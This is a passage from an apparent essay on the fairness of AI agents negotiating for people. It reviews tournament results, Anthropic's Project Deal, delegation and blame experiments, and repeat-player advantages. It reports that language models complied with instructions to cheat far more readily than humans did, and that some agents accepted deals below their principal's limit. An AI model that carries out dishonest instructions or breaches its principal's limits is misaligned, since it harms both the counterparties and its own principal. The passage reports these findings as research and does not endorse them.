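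Both studies are correlational, so some people may have judged the process favorably because they liked the deal. Still, the finding matters for contracts that the parties have to abide by afterwards. In *Just Negotiation*, Hollander-Blumoff argues that writing on legal negotiation has focused too much on the terms and too little on how people reach them.

Psychologists have found that fair treatment makes the most difference when the result is poor. This helps an honest agent that has to deliver bad terms, but a greedy agent can also use courtesy to get bad terms accepted. A supplier who gets 30% of the surplus from a courteous agent may complain less than one who gets 45% from a rude agent. We therefore can't tell from a supplier's acceptance whether a procedure made the division fair or only made an unfair division easier to take.

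### The case for judging conduct

Rules of conduct are easier to check than rules about how the surplus is divided. Suppose the seller's agent says somebody else has offered $9,500. An auditor can find the statement in the transcript and ask the seller for evidence of the other offer. The auditor doesn't need to know the buyer's limit or how large the surplus was.

Software can keep a clearer record of a negotiation. In the simulator that Bergemann and colleagues built for their experiment, an agent makes binding offers with one command and sends messages with another, so the system can log each offer, acceptance and refusal without interpreting the conversation. It also stores the agent's private reasoning, which the counterpart can't see. An auditor could compare this reasoning with what the agent told the counterpart, although a model's written reasoning isn't always a reliable account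 of how it reached a decision.

A procedural standard also leaves the division to the parties. A seller who wants to sell the car by Friday can accept $8,300 without explaining why $9,000 would have been fairer. In the hall example, the film company and the dance school could easily agree not to lie about how many days they can use, even if they never agreed on whether the Nash or the egalitarian solution is fair.

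The parties could still disagree about what conduct is fair. Many people would condemn a seller for inventing a rival bidder but regard "I can't go below $9,000" as ordinary bluffing, even if the seller would take $8,000. But the parties can agree on rules before the negotiation, when neither side knows whether a rule will help or hurt it.

### Winning within the rules

Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reported in December that Yale University was highlighting new research on which AI model wins when two agents bargain. The report doesn't name the models or give the results. It almost certainly refers to the tournament by Bergemann and colleagues, most of whom work at Yale. That tournament had the same number of negotiations and models. It was published in April and used models from 2025, so it is better evidence of how much agents can differ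 than of which one is best now.

Each of the five models played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 goods. The seller posted a price, and the two then had up to ten rounds to agree. For 400 of the goods, a deal could benefit both sides. The table gives each model's average share of the surplus in the deals it reached on those goods, and the car price that would correspond to that share.

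| Model | Share as buyer | Car price when buying | Share as seller | Car price when selling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | $9,056 | 77.0% | $9,540 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | $9,102 | 72.6% | $9,452 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | $9,298 | 49.6% | $8,992 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | $9,318 | 57.7% | $9,154 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | $9,514 | 57.6% | $9,152 |

Some pairings were more lopsided. When o3 sold to Gemini 2.5 Flash, it took 88.4% of the surplus, which would put the car's price at $9,768. When o3 bought from DeepSeek-V3, it took 61.8%, which would put the price at $8,764. The prices differ by about $1,000, although the limits are the same in both cases.

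As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its limit, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then made larger concessions than any other seller and still closed 95.6% of the possible deals. A rule against lying doesn't forbid an agent to open high and then concede. But Bergemann and colleagues didn't measure lying, and their prompts recommended pressure tactics, so an honest version of o3 might have won somewhat less.

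Gemini 2.5 Flash, which conceded fastest as a buyer, got only a 17% share among the fifth of buyers with the lowest limits, compared with 30% among the fifth with the highest. The corresponding shares for o3 stayed between 44% and 50%. A weak agent may therefore lose a larger share of its principal's potential gain on cheap purchases, where there is little room for mistakes, than on expensive ones.

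For the other 200 goods, the seller's limit was above the buyer's, so the only sensible result was no deal. But GPT-4.1, selling to o3, agreed to a price below its own limit in 11.5% of these cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%. Nozick's argument relies on consent, which normally shows that a person expects to benefit. An agent's consent is much weaker evidence of benefit if the agent sometimes accepts terms its principal has ruled out.

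The gap between agents is smaller in some other tests. Stanford HAI describes simulated retail negotiations in which buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than they would have if both agents had been equally capable. On a $9,000 car, that is $180, or 9% of the surplus.

A model that is more capable in general does not always bargain better. Shah and colleagues found that bargaining did not improve with general capability, although they tested only four models. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, DeepSeek-V3 came third as a buyer and last as a seller.

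Training can also change an agent's ability so much that two firms starting with the same model end up with very unequal negotiators. When Bergemann and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on examples of another model's negotiations, its share as a buyer against GPT-4.1 rose from 22% to 41%. They then trained it further by trial and error, with a reward that made closing a deal more attractive than walking away, and its share fell to 20%.

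### Project Deal

In Anthropic's Project Deal, AI agents negotiated for real people, who, unlike simulated principals, could say whether they felt cheated. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office and gave each of them $100 to trade with. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. The agents then posted goods, haggled and closed deals in Slack, the company's messaging system, without consulting anyone.

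Anthropic ran four parallel markets with the same people and goods. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting an agent that used Opus or one that used the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants then met to hand over the goods.

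People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Anthropic also compared prices for the 161 items that sold in at least two of the markets. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. If we add these differences, Haiku selling to Opus would get about $5 less than Opus selling the same item to Haiku, which is a quarter of the average price of about $20. Anthropic notes that the agents chose their own trading partners, so the estimates may be too high if Opus was better at finding good opportunities.

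In one case, a seller's Opus agent suggested about $75 for an old folding bike that needed repairs. The buyer's agent, also Opus, offered $55, and they split the difference at $65. When Haiku represented the seller, the same buyer got the same bike for $38, though neither price looks outrageous on its own.

Participants' instructions to their agents mattered less than which model negotiated for them. Some participants told their agents to be nice to colleagues, and others told them to drive a hard bargain. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for these higher asking prices, aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on sellers' prices. They also had no significant effect on the chance of a sale or on what buyers paid.

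Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a later experiment with books, also found that the model mattered more than the instructions. But 69 people are too few to rule out a modest effect. In the much larger competition that MIT Sloan describes, aggressive agents did reach an impasse more often.

The participants hardly noticed the difference between the models. They rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where either end meant the deal was unfair to one side and 4 was the midpoint. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 those with Haiku, a difference that could be due to chance.

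Averages this close to the middle do not prove the deals were fair. On this scale, a deal very unfair to the seller and one very unfair to the buyer average to 4. The raters also lacked the information needed to judge the division. They could see their results from all four markets, but not which model had represented them, and they had no reliable way of knowing the other person's limit. Someone who sells a bike for $38 after asking for at least $30 may be content, but would feel differently after learning that the buyer would have paid $65.

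The setting probably made people more forgiving too, since they were trading spare belongings with colleagues and using their employer's money. Only 52 of the 69 participants finished the survey, and Anthropic calls the experiment a pilot with a self-selected group. Because Opus was assigned at random in the mixed markets, the experiment is good evidence that the model affected these people's results. It also shows that a gap can exist without the losers noticing. It can't show how large the gap would be between a household and a retailer, or how often people would overlook it when the stakes were higher.

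That random assignment also made Project Deal fairer than most markets in one respect. Everyone in the mixed markets had the same chance of getting the better agent, as in the lotteries that participants accepted in Bolton and colleagues' study. In an ordinary market, the better agent is likely to go to whoever can pay for it.

### Equal agents, disclosure and outcome checks

If unequal ability is what makes honest bargaining unfair, a marketplace could help by giving both sides the same agent, but this wouldn't guarantee an equal split. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, the seller took 51.5% of the surplus when DeepSeek-V3 bargained with itself and 67.7% when o3 did. In the car sale, those shares correspond to prices of $9,030 and $9,354. Posting the first price seems to have helped o3, the stronger model, much more.

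A marketplace could also let the principals bring different agents, run the negotiation twice, swapping the agents the second time, and average the two prices. If the better agent sells the car for $9,600 when it represents the seller and buys it for $8,700 when it represents the buyer, the average is $9,150, whichever principal brought that agent. This removes the advantage of having the better agent, though not any advantage of being the seller. Each agent would need to know both principals' limits, so the marketplace would have to use a separate copy of each agent for each negotiation and prevent the copies from sharing information.

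In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, worry that agents will negotiate so often that small differences in ability add up to large inequalities between their users. They suggest giving every user the same amount of a virtual currency that their agents can use to bid for shared resources such as computing power. In one example, two assistants want to book the same holiday accommodation. One pays the other to give way, and the assistant that gives way can spend the payment on something its user cares about more.

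The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who judged such an auction by envy-freeness, meaning that no one prefers another person's purchases and leftover money to their own. Tomašev and colleagues concede that a more capable agent may still bid better. Suppose two users start with 100 credits each and want identical computing slots. If one user's agent gets a slot for 30 credits and the other's pays 50, the second user would rather have the first user's slot and remaining 70 credits. The auction then fails Dworkin's test, even though the budgets were equal and the bids were honest.

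The proposal also leaves out people who have no agent, unless somebody provides for them separately. It suits a common pool of resources better than a private sale, in which the seller already owns the car and the buyer already has the money.

Disclosure is less ambitious. If a Haiku user in Project Deal had known about the stronger model, they might have set a higher minimum price or kept the bike. Tomašev and colleagues describe digital credentials that a marketplace could sign and other agents could check. A credential might record how an agent performed in a standard set of negotiations.

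That record would be hard to reduce to a single figure. DeepSeek-V3 would need one rating as a buyer and another as a seller, and further training could make either out of date. Qian and colleagues also show that agents that perform equally well may bargain in quite different ways, so results provide little information about conduct.

Disclosure could hurt the weaker side, because a seller's agent that learns it faces a poor negotiator may open higher and hold out longer. It therefore makes more sense to require disclosure from the stronger party. Firms may not disclose voluntarily. In Xie's model, sellers provide too little verification when they ignore the checking costs it would save buyers, and can provide too much when verification helps them extract more.

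The remaining option is to check the outcome. The simplest check is ordinary code that blocks any deal worse than the principal's limit. It would have stopped GPT-4.1 from selling below its limit to o3, and it needs no information about the other side. But it would still let a buyer with a $10,000 limit pay $9,768.

To catch that price, the checker needs some idea of what a fair price would be. Bargaining then becomes more like Rawls's criminal trial than his fair bet, because we judge the result by a standard independent of how the parties reached it. Suppose both principals tell a neutral program their limits, and the program allows neither side more than 70% of the surplus. The highest permitted price for the car is $9,400. If the buyer claims a limit of $9,600 instead of $10,000, the highest permitted price falls to $9,120, so the buyer again has an incentive to lie.

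Comparable sales are harder to manipulate. If similar cars sell for $8,800, the program could hold any deal more than $500 from that price until both principals had reviewed it. It would hold the sale at $9,768 without knowing either principal's limit. A more capable agent could still move the price anywhere between $8,300 and $9,300, a range equal to half the $2,000 surplus.

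## Delegated bargaining and the agent as a moral buffer

A marketplace can hold an unusual price for review, but harsh terms often start with the principal's instructions. Suppose the car seller tells the agent to "get the best price you can", and the agent gets $9,900 from a buyer whose old car has just broken down. The seller might never have asked for that much face to face. If the buyer complains, the seller, who never named the price, can blame the software, and the company that makes the software can blame the seller's instruction.

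A *moral buffer* is an agent whose presence lets a principal gain from harsh terms while taking or feeling less of the blame. Economists have tested the idea mostly with human agents and more recently with machines, and the results are mixed.

### Hiring an agent who shares less

Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, ran three experiments in which principals repeatedly had money to share with a recipient who couldn't refuse. Some principals decided for themselves how much to give. Others hired agents to decide for them, and their recipients got significantly less, often close to nothing.

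Principals could choose agents by their past behaviour, and agents earned a fixed fee each time a principal hired them. Generous agents therefore lost business, and principals didn't have to ask anyone to give less. In the first five rounds, recipients received about as much as they did without agents. The amounts then fell as principals switched to agents who gave less. Hamman and colleagues suggest that principals don't feel they are behaving unfairly because "they simply hire agents".

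A firm that buys an AI negotiator can do the same. A sales manager who picks o3 over DeepSeek-V3 for its record in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament has in effect chosen to give customers 23% of the surplus instead of 50%, without having to say so.

Human agents can also make offers more generous. In *Delegated bargaining in a competitive agent market* (Choy, Hamman and colleagues, 2015), principals hired agents to make their offers in a variant of the ultimatum game. Offers were significantly higher when principals had to use agents than when they made the offers themselves. Choy and colleagues conclude that the result depends on the responder's power to refuse and on the agent's contract. For example, an agent who loses a fee when the responder refuses has a reason to offer more.

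*On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game* (2022) also found no evidence that an agent's presence made proposers more selfish. Here the agent had no stake in the result, and the proposer had to name an amount for the agent to offer. On average, proposers named about half the money, whether the agent had to offer that amount or could choose a different one.

In both experiments, a stingy offer could leave the proposer with nothing, a risk that Hamman and colleagues' principals never faced. Unlike those principals, proposers in the 2022 experiment had to specify the amount the other person would get.

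### Who gets the blame

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) used punishment to measure blame. Each group had a principal, a potential delegate and two receivers, with 20 points to divide. The fair division gave everyone 5 points. The unfair one gave the principal and the delegate 9 each and the receivers 1 each. The principal could choose a division or leave the choice to the delegate. One receiver could then give up a point to deduct up to 7 points from the others.

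The table shows the average number of points that receivers took after an unfair division. In one version, the principal could delegate only to a simulated die, which had a 40% chance of choosing the unfair division. In another, the principal could choose the fair division or delegate, but couldn't choose the unfair one directly.

| How the unfair division came about | Taken from the principal | Taken from the second player |
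|---|---|---|
| The principal chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The principal delegated and the delegate chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The principal delegated and the die chose it | 2.98 | 0.68 |
| The principal could only be fair or delegate, and the delegate chose it | 1.53 | 2.85 |

Delegating to a person reduced the principal's punishment by more than two thirds. After punishment, principals who delegated could expect 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair division and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. Only 17% of principals delegated when receivers had no power to punish, but 56% did when receivers could punish.

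Experience didn't weaken the effect. In a version with ten rounds, receivers kept punishing mainly the delegates, and the share of principals who delegated rose from 53% in the first half to 66% in the second.

Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that people assign responsibility according to how much each choice raised the probability of the unfair result. In the main experiment, that probability was about 39% before anyone moved. Delegating raised it to 40%, because two in five delegates chose the unfair division. A delegate who then chose that division raised it to 100%. By this measure, the principal is responsible for about 2% of the increase and the delegate for 98%. The measure explained the differences in punishment better than theories based on unequal outcomes or unkind intentions.

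Under the same measure, however, a principal is fully responsible for the unfair division if they delegate to an AI agent that is known to take all it can. If everybody expects the agent to choose that division, the decision to delegate by itself raises its probability to 100%.

People are more lenient than Bartling and Fischbacher's measure implies, however. Under that measure, a principal who delegates to a die is also fully responsible, since a die can't be responsible for anything. But receivers took 2.98 points from these principals and 4.64 from principals in the same version of the experiment who chose the unfair division directly. In 2013, Regine Oexl and Zachary Grossman found that principals could shift blame even to an intermediary who had only unfair divisions to choose from.

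Coffman (2011), in *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, found a similar effect with completely passive intermediaries. A player could keep money from a poorer player directly, or take it from an intermediary who would otherwise have passed it on. An observer could then punish only that player. Observers punished less when there was an intermediary, even if the poorer player ended up with nothing. An intermediary may therefore reduce punishment even when it makes no decision and there is nobody else to punish.

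Principals can also claim to have delegated when they haven't. In *Lying about Delegation*, Sutan and Vranceanu gave proposers in an ultimatum game 200 units to divide. An honest proposer who made the decision kept 120 and offered the responder 80. A dishonest one could keep 160, offer 30, and pay a "scapegoat" 10 to pose as the one who chose the offer. The responder saw only the offer and the proposer's message.

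Many proposers lied about having delegated. Responders accepted the poor offer more readily in games that allowed this lie, and most readily when delegates could refuse to act as scapegoats, as about a fifth did. The option to refuse may have made the claim of delegation easier to believe.

Lying about who set a price limit is easier when software does the negotiating, because the supplier can't see who set it. A purchasing manager can decide to pay suppliers no more than $70 a unit and have the chatbot write that "the system" doesn't allow a higher offer.

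### The value of a delegate who can't give way

Delegation can also win better terms by making a threat credible, as Schelling described in *The Strategy of Conflict*. Suppose the car seller orders an agent to accept nothing below $9,800 and then becomes unreachable. A buyer with a limit of $10,000 can gain $200 or nothing, and pleading won't help because the agent has no authority to accept less. If the buyer believes this and cares only about money, the seller gets $1,800 of the $2,000 surplus.

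Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, showed that proposers in an ultimatum game got a larger share when a delegate made the offer, whether they had to use one or chose to. Offers in this game are final anyway, so the gain did not come from the delegate making them firmer.

Sutan and Vranceanu suggest two reasons. Responders may no longer be able to blame the proposer for the offer, or they may not want to hurt the delegate, who loses a payment if they refuse. Only the first reason easily applies to AI agents, since a program has no fee to lose. But the Osaka students rarely refused offers from an AI when its earnings might go to another participant, and they seem to have been similarly reluctant to hurt someone.

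Responders who delegated unobserved received a smaller share, because proposers thought the delegate would be more willing to accept a tough offer. A buyer whose AI agent has a reputation for conceding could have the same problem.

Firm instructions also cause deals to fail. *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game* describes an experiment by Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000) in which 6% of negotiations failed when the parties met face to face. When principals could instruct an agent only once, about 15% failed, mainly because of the limits the principals had set. Paying agents a commission rather than a fixed fee made surprisingly little difference. Principals who paid a fixed fee set tighter limits because they trusted the agent's incentives less.

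AI agents could make this worse, because it can be harder to get concessions from a program than from a person, and the two principals may give their agents limits that rule out any deal.

### What the principal has to write down

In a 2018 paper, *Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People's Interests Are Represented by Autonomous Agents*, Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch found that people who programmed an agent to play the ultimatum game made fairer offers than people who played directly. The experiments on blame might have led us to expect the reverse, with people giving machines harsh instructions.

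Fear of refusal can't fully explain why people are fairer when they program an agent, because the same effect appeared in the impunity game. In that game, a responder who refuses gives up their own share but the proposer keeps theirs, so a selfish proposer has no reason to offer anything. De Melo and colleagues argue that programming makes people take a broader view and rely on social norms. In another of their experiments, people decided in advance what they would do in each situation, with no agent involved, and this also made them fairer. The effect may therefore come from planning ahead, whether or not a machine carries out the plan.

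These principals were also less likely to accept unfair offers through an agent and, in a fuller negotiation, less likely to reach a deal with an unfair counterpart. A designer who gets people to plan ahead may therefore see more equal terms but also more failed talks.

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*, published in *Nature* in 2025, Nils Köbis and colleagues describe 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. The studies mostly used a task in which people report die rolls and earn more for higher numbers. About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Among those who had a machine report for them, honesty depended on how they instructed it.

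Some participants wrote a rule for each roll, such as what to report when the die shows a 2. To cheat, they had to write down a false number, and about 75% stayed honest. Others chose example data for the machine to learn from, and about half were honest. A third group only set a dial between maximum accuracy and maximum profit, and between 12% and 16% were honest.

Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language for either a human agent or a language model. Principals didn't always ask the models to cheat more than they asked the humans to, but when the instructions called for outright cheating, the models were far more likely to comply than the humans were. Explicitly forbidding the particular form of cheating reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. A human delegate may refuse, as a fifth did in Sutan and Vranceanu's experiment, and this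 gives the other side some protection that a compliant model doesn't.

The two lines of research are consistent if we consider what the principals had to specify. In de Melo and colleagues' games, principals had to state what the other person would get. In the die task, people who wrote rules had to state the false report they wanted, and they cheated much less than people who set a dial. Someone who turns the dial to "profit" can seek the money without asking for a lie. Hamman and colleagues' principals were in a similar position because they only picked an agent and didn't have to ask for anything.

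This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from tasks quite unlike bargaining. A person who misreports a die roll takes money from a research budget, not from another negotiator. People who wrote explicit rules were also less honest than people who reported for themselves, so making the choice visible reduced dishonesty without eliminating it. A direct test would have people bargain through an AI agent and vary only how they instruct it, but none of these experiments did that.

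### Advisers, coaches and delegates

Even a visible choice matters only if people are willing to hand over the bargaining, and many aren't. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people in groups of three play the chip-trading game from Qian and colleagues' study. Everyone played three games, and Gemini 2.5 Flash helped in a different way in each. As an adviser, the model suggested a move that the player could change. As a coach, it commented on a move the player had drafted. As a delegate, it made the move itself, and the player could see its reasons but couldn't stop it.

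Players could ignore the help, and they used it for only 43% to 55% of their offers. When asked which kind they would want next time, 44% of players chose the adviser, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted none. People who liked the adviser often mentioned keeping control.

The delegate seemed to produce the best results. Groups with access to it gained more than human groups in the earlier study, by 8.4% of the largest possible surplus, while the adviser and the coach made little difference. The delegate's advantage was no longer statistically significant after Zhu, Thain and colleagues corrected for the three comparisons. The human groups also came from a separate experiment, so the comparison is weaker than one between randomly assigned groups.

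The paper attributes the adviser's poor results to a "human filter", meaning people ignored the model's ideas or changed them into smaller, safer trades. Players did change 29% of the offers they requested from the adviser, and made the trade smaller in about half of those cases. But accepted AI-assisted offers created almost as much joint gain per trade in adviser games (3.20) as in delegate games (3.29). The gap was bigger for offers that people made without help (2.68 in adviser games and 3.11 in delegate games), and editing can't explain that. Players also had only a minute to make each offer, and the model used more than ten seconds of it, which left people with the adviser and the coach less time to think.

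The delegate doesn't appear to have exploited people who bargained for themselves. In games where a delegate was available, people who never used it for their offers gained about 22% more than people in the human groups, and slightly more than those who did use it. This too could be chance, and better bargainers may have been more likely to decline help.

However, the researchers wrote the delegate's instructions, so the players couldn't tell it how greedy to be. The others in the group also couldn't tell which offers came from an AI, so nobody could shift blame onto one. The experiment shows that people value control over their bargaining, but not what they would do if they could control how much the other side gets.

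### Asking the principal to choose

A designer could give people that control by having the agent ask for a fairness setting before it negotiates. But a slider from "fair" to "best deal" would have the same defect as the dial in Köbis and colleagues' study, because a seller could move it to "best deal" without thinking about what the buyer will pay.

A better setting would state the consequences. The agent usually can't offer a choice between 50% and 90% of the surplus, because it doesn't know the buyer's limit. But it can ask questions the seller understands, such as "Similar cars sell for $8,800. Should I ask for more if the buyer seems desperate?" or "May I mention another bidder if there isn't one?" A seller who answers yes has decided how to treat the buyer, and the agent can store the answer. Some sellers would still say yes, just as a quarter of the people who wrote rules cheated.

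The menu also has to include the harsh options. An app that offered only "split the gain evenly" and "let the agent decide" would resemble the version of Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment in which principals could be fair or delegate but couldn't choose the unfair division themselves. In that version, 78% of principals delegated. Receivers punished them only slightly more than in the main experiment, although delegating was now the only way to get the unfair division. Such an app would give greedy principals a respectable way to seek an unfair division.

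Zhu, Thain and colleagues propose a different safeguard, a veto window. The agent would show its principal each planned trade and the reasons for it, then proceed unless the principal objected in time. A seller who sees "$9,900, buyer's car has broken down" can't claim ignorance afterwards. But letting a deal go through is easier than asking for $9,900, so a veto window may stop fewer such deals than asking the principal in advance. If principals feel they have to check every trade, they also lose much of the benefit of delegating.

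By Bartling and Fischbacher's measure, leaving the choice open should restore responsibility at least in part. When the seller has told the agent to charge desperate buyers more, the agent adds little to the probability of a harsh price by obeying. If the seller left the question blank and the software company's default was to charge as much as the buyer would pay, the company bears much of the responsibility. The receivers in these experiments could see who had made the decision, but a buyer can blame the right party only after finding out what the seller chose.

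Showing the buyer the settings during the talks would be risky. A buyer who learns that the seller has chosen to be generous can push for more. A harsh setting could also give the seller leverage, because an agent that can prove its principal won't accept less than $9,800 has the commitment that Schelling described. It would be safer to keep the record private until the deal is done and release it if there is a dispute.

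In a company, the person who chooses the setting may not be the one who profits from it. A junior buyer might select "press suppliers as hard as possible" to meet the department's savings target, while the director who set the target never has to make that choice. The record should therefore also name whoever approved the target, because otherwise the employee replaces the software as the company's moral buffer.

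## One AI system against many people who bargain once

A company sets up its agent once, and the agent then bargains with thousands of people, most of whom it will never deal with again. In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the legal scholar Marc Galanter described a similar imbalance in American lawsuits. He divided the parties into "one-shotters", such as an injured motorist or a divorcing spouse, and "repeat players", such as insurance companies, which handle the same kind of case again and again. No single case matters much to a repeat player, and it has the resources to plan for the whole series.

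Most of the advantages Galanter lists for repeat players come from knowing more, being able to commit themselves more convincingly, and helping to write the rules.

Studies of trial courts generally found that governments win more often than businesses, and businesses more often than individuals, as Farole notes in *Reexamining Litigant Success in State Supreme Courts* (1999). These win rates are hard to interpret because repeat players can settle the cases they expect to lose, which raises their rate in court. Galanter also suggests that the most successful repeat players may be those whose opponents give up, and the win rates don't include those victories because they never reach a court.

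### What ten thousand claims teach

Suppose a courier company loses 10,000 parcels a year, each worth $300, and has an AI agent settle the claims by chat. The agent makes each claimant one offer. A claimant who refuses can go to a tribunal, which always awards the full $300 and costs the courier another $60 in fees. Going to the tribunal takes time and effort, which some claimants mind much more than others.

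The courier doesn't know how much the claimants mind, so its agent tests four offers, each on 100 randomly chosen claimants. The last column includes $360 for every refusal.

| Offer | Claimants who accept | Courier's average cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| $120 | 40% | $264 |
| $180 | 70% | $234 |
| $240 | 85% | $258 |
| $300 | 100% | $300 |

The agent then offers $180 to the other 9,600 claimants. The test cost the courier $12,000 compared with offering $180 from the start. Compared with offering everyone $240, the courier still saves about $228,000 in the first year.

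Each claimant sees only their own offer. Someone offered $180 doesn't know that another person got $300 for an identical parcel that morning, or that a refusal would cost the courier $360. If this claimant would give up $130 to avoid the tribunal, any settlement between $170 and $360 benefits both sides. The $180 offer gives the claimant $10 of the $190 surplus.

The advantage depends on volume. A courier that loses 40 parcels a year would need ten years to run the same test. Volume also lets the larger courier take risks, since a few bad results among thousands hardly matter to it, while a claimant with only one parcel can't spread the risk.

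Human employees used to limit these advantages. Galanter cites evidence that insurers overpaid small injury claims and underpaid large ones, and attributes the overpayments partly to the cost of handling claims and the pressure on staff to close files. An insurer with an AI agent spends almost nothing on an extra round of haggling, so people with small claims may lose these overpayments. According to Walsh's summary, the MIT competition also suggested that AI agents can prepare with unusual consistency across hundreds or thousands of negotiations.

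ZipRecruiter's experiment with ten randomly assigned prices was a test of the same kind, and it pointed to a price more than three times the old one. Evidence on AI agents that bargain is thinner. Pactum's *Can AI Negotiate?* advertises up to 10,000 simultaneous supplier negotiations that draw on past outcomes, but this is a vendor's account of its product and doesn't establish that suppliers get worse terms as the records accumulate. The MIT competition can't show this either, because entrants submitted their final agents before the tournament and couldn't revise them in response to the results. Such records can be valuable, though, since Bergemann and colleagues' small model became a much better buyer after training on another model's negotiations.

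Some of the largest data come from Uber, which sets prices without haggling. Manchon and two co-authors cite a University of Oxford analysis of more than 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in Britain. After Uber introduced a new pricing algorithm in 2023, passengers paid more per trip, while drivers' hourly earnings, adjusted for inflation but before costs, fell from over £22 to just over £19. Uber's share of fares rose from around 25% to 29%. Uber said it did not recognise the figures. A before-and-after comparison also can't isolate the effect of the algorithm. Still, Uber's system has data on both sides of every trip, while the passenger and the driver each see a single figure.

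Experience may help less when the parties can enlarge the surplus. Slonim and Leider (2006), in *Does experience always pay?*, note that experienced players had beaten novices in two earlier experiments where one player's gain was the other's loss, but found that the two groups earned similar amounts in four games where the total could vary. The courier's claims resemble the first kind of game, and a supply contract with several issues is closer to the second.

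### The value of being known to refuse

A one-time claimant who says they will refuse anything under $280 is hard to believe, because they have no record of refusing offers. A repeat player does have a record, and Galanter notes that its interest in protecting that record makes its threats more credible.

Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, show how much a player can gain from its record. In their model, one long-lived player faces a series of opponents who each play once but observe everything that happened before. The strategy to which the long-lived player would most like to commit publicly is called its Stackelberg strategy. If the opponents think there is at least a small chance that the player is bound to this strategy, then in any equilibrium a sufficiently patient player earns nearly as much as public commitment would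 bring, or more. Manea, in *Reputation*, contrasts this with the same game when opponents are certain the player is not bound, in which case a wide range of payoffs is possible.

Suppose a firm's agent buys used laptops, each worth $400 to the firm and $200 to its owner. An owner asks for either $280 or $360, and the agent accepts or refuses. In a single deal the agent should accept $360, because the firm still gains $40. The owner would gain $160 at $360 and $80 at $280, so asking for $360 makes sense only if the chance of refusal is below 50%.

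Suppose owners start with a 1% suspicion that the agent can't pay more than $280. Each time the agent refuses $360, that suspicion at least doubles, because the owner who asked for $360 thought the agent would probably accept. After six refusals the suspicion is at least 64%, and every later owner asks for $280. The firm has given up at most $240, or $40 per refusal, and now earns $120 on each laptop. A flexible agent can achieve this by refusing as an inflexible one would. People may also be more willing to believe that a program is inflexible than that a person is. If owners started with a suspicion of 30%, one refusal would be enough.

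If owners can easily sell elsewhere, a firm may do best with a reputation for paying well rather than a harsh one. But a reputation for paying well can be harder to build. Fudenberg and Levine's result needs changing when the players move in turn, because opponents may not be able to tell some of the long-lived player's strategies apart. The agent can show that it refuses $360 when an owner asks for it, but it can't show that it pays well if owners stay away because they expect to be cheated.

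Reputation can also matter within one negotiation. Roger Myerson studied haggling in which one side has a small chance of being bound to a fixed demand. As the survey *Reputational Bargaining* explains, when both sides are patient, the side that might be bound gets nearly everything it demands, however much either side loses from delay.

Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, allow for obstinacy on both sides. Flexible bargainers pretend to be obstinate, and each waits for the other to give in. The longer they wait, the more likely each seems to be truly obstinate. In equilibrium, both must become certain of the other's obstinacy at the same moment, so the one who seems less likely to be obstinate at the start has to make up the difference by often giving in immediately.

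For example, suppose a company's agent and a customer are equally patient and each demands 60% of the surplus. The agent has a 10% chance of being obstinate, and the customer has a 1% chance. The customer gives in immediately with 90% probability, so a customer who holds out is 10% likely to be obstinate, the same as the agent. A flexible agent can expect about 58% of the surplus and a flexible customer 40%, although they differ only in what each believes about the other.

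This theory supports expecting an advantage more strongly than it supports any particular estimate of its size. *Optimally Stubborn* (Sanktjohanser, 2022) shows that when obstinate bargainers are rare and can choose their opening demands, any feasible payoff for a flexible bargainer can arise in equilibrium.

In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) tested Abreu and Gul's model in the laboratory. Participants stated their demands, and if these were incompatible, they repeatedly chose whether to insist or give in. As predicted, participants imitated the obstinate players that the experimenters had introduced. But participants also made aggressive demands more often and held out longer than the model predicts, so pretending to be stubborn wasted more of the surplus than predicted.

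The experiment in *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types* (Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen, 2022) included computer players that always demanded 70% of a sum that shrank by 10% each round. When participants could leave with a third of the sum, delay and imitation of the stubborn players both fell sharply, because nobody had reason to accept the 30% on offer. But participants left more often than theory predicts, apparently because they disliked unequal terms, and total gains were no better than without the option to leave. A stubborn AI agent therefore has little power over someone with a decent alternative, though the two may still miss a deal that would benefit both.

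### Rules the customer did not write

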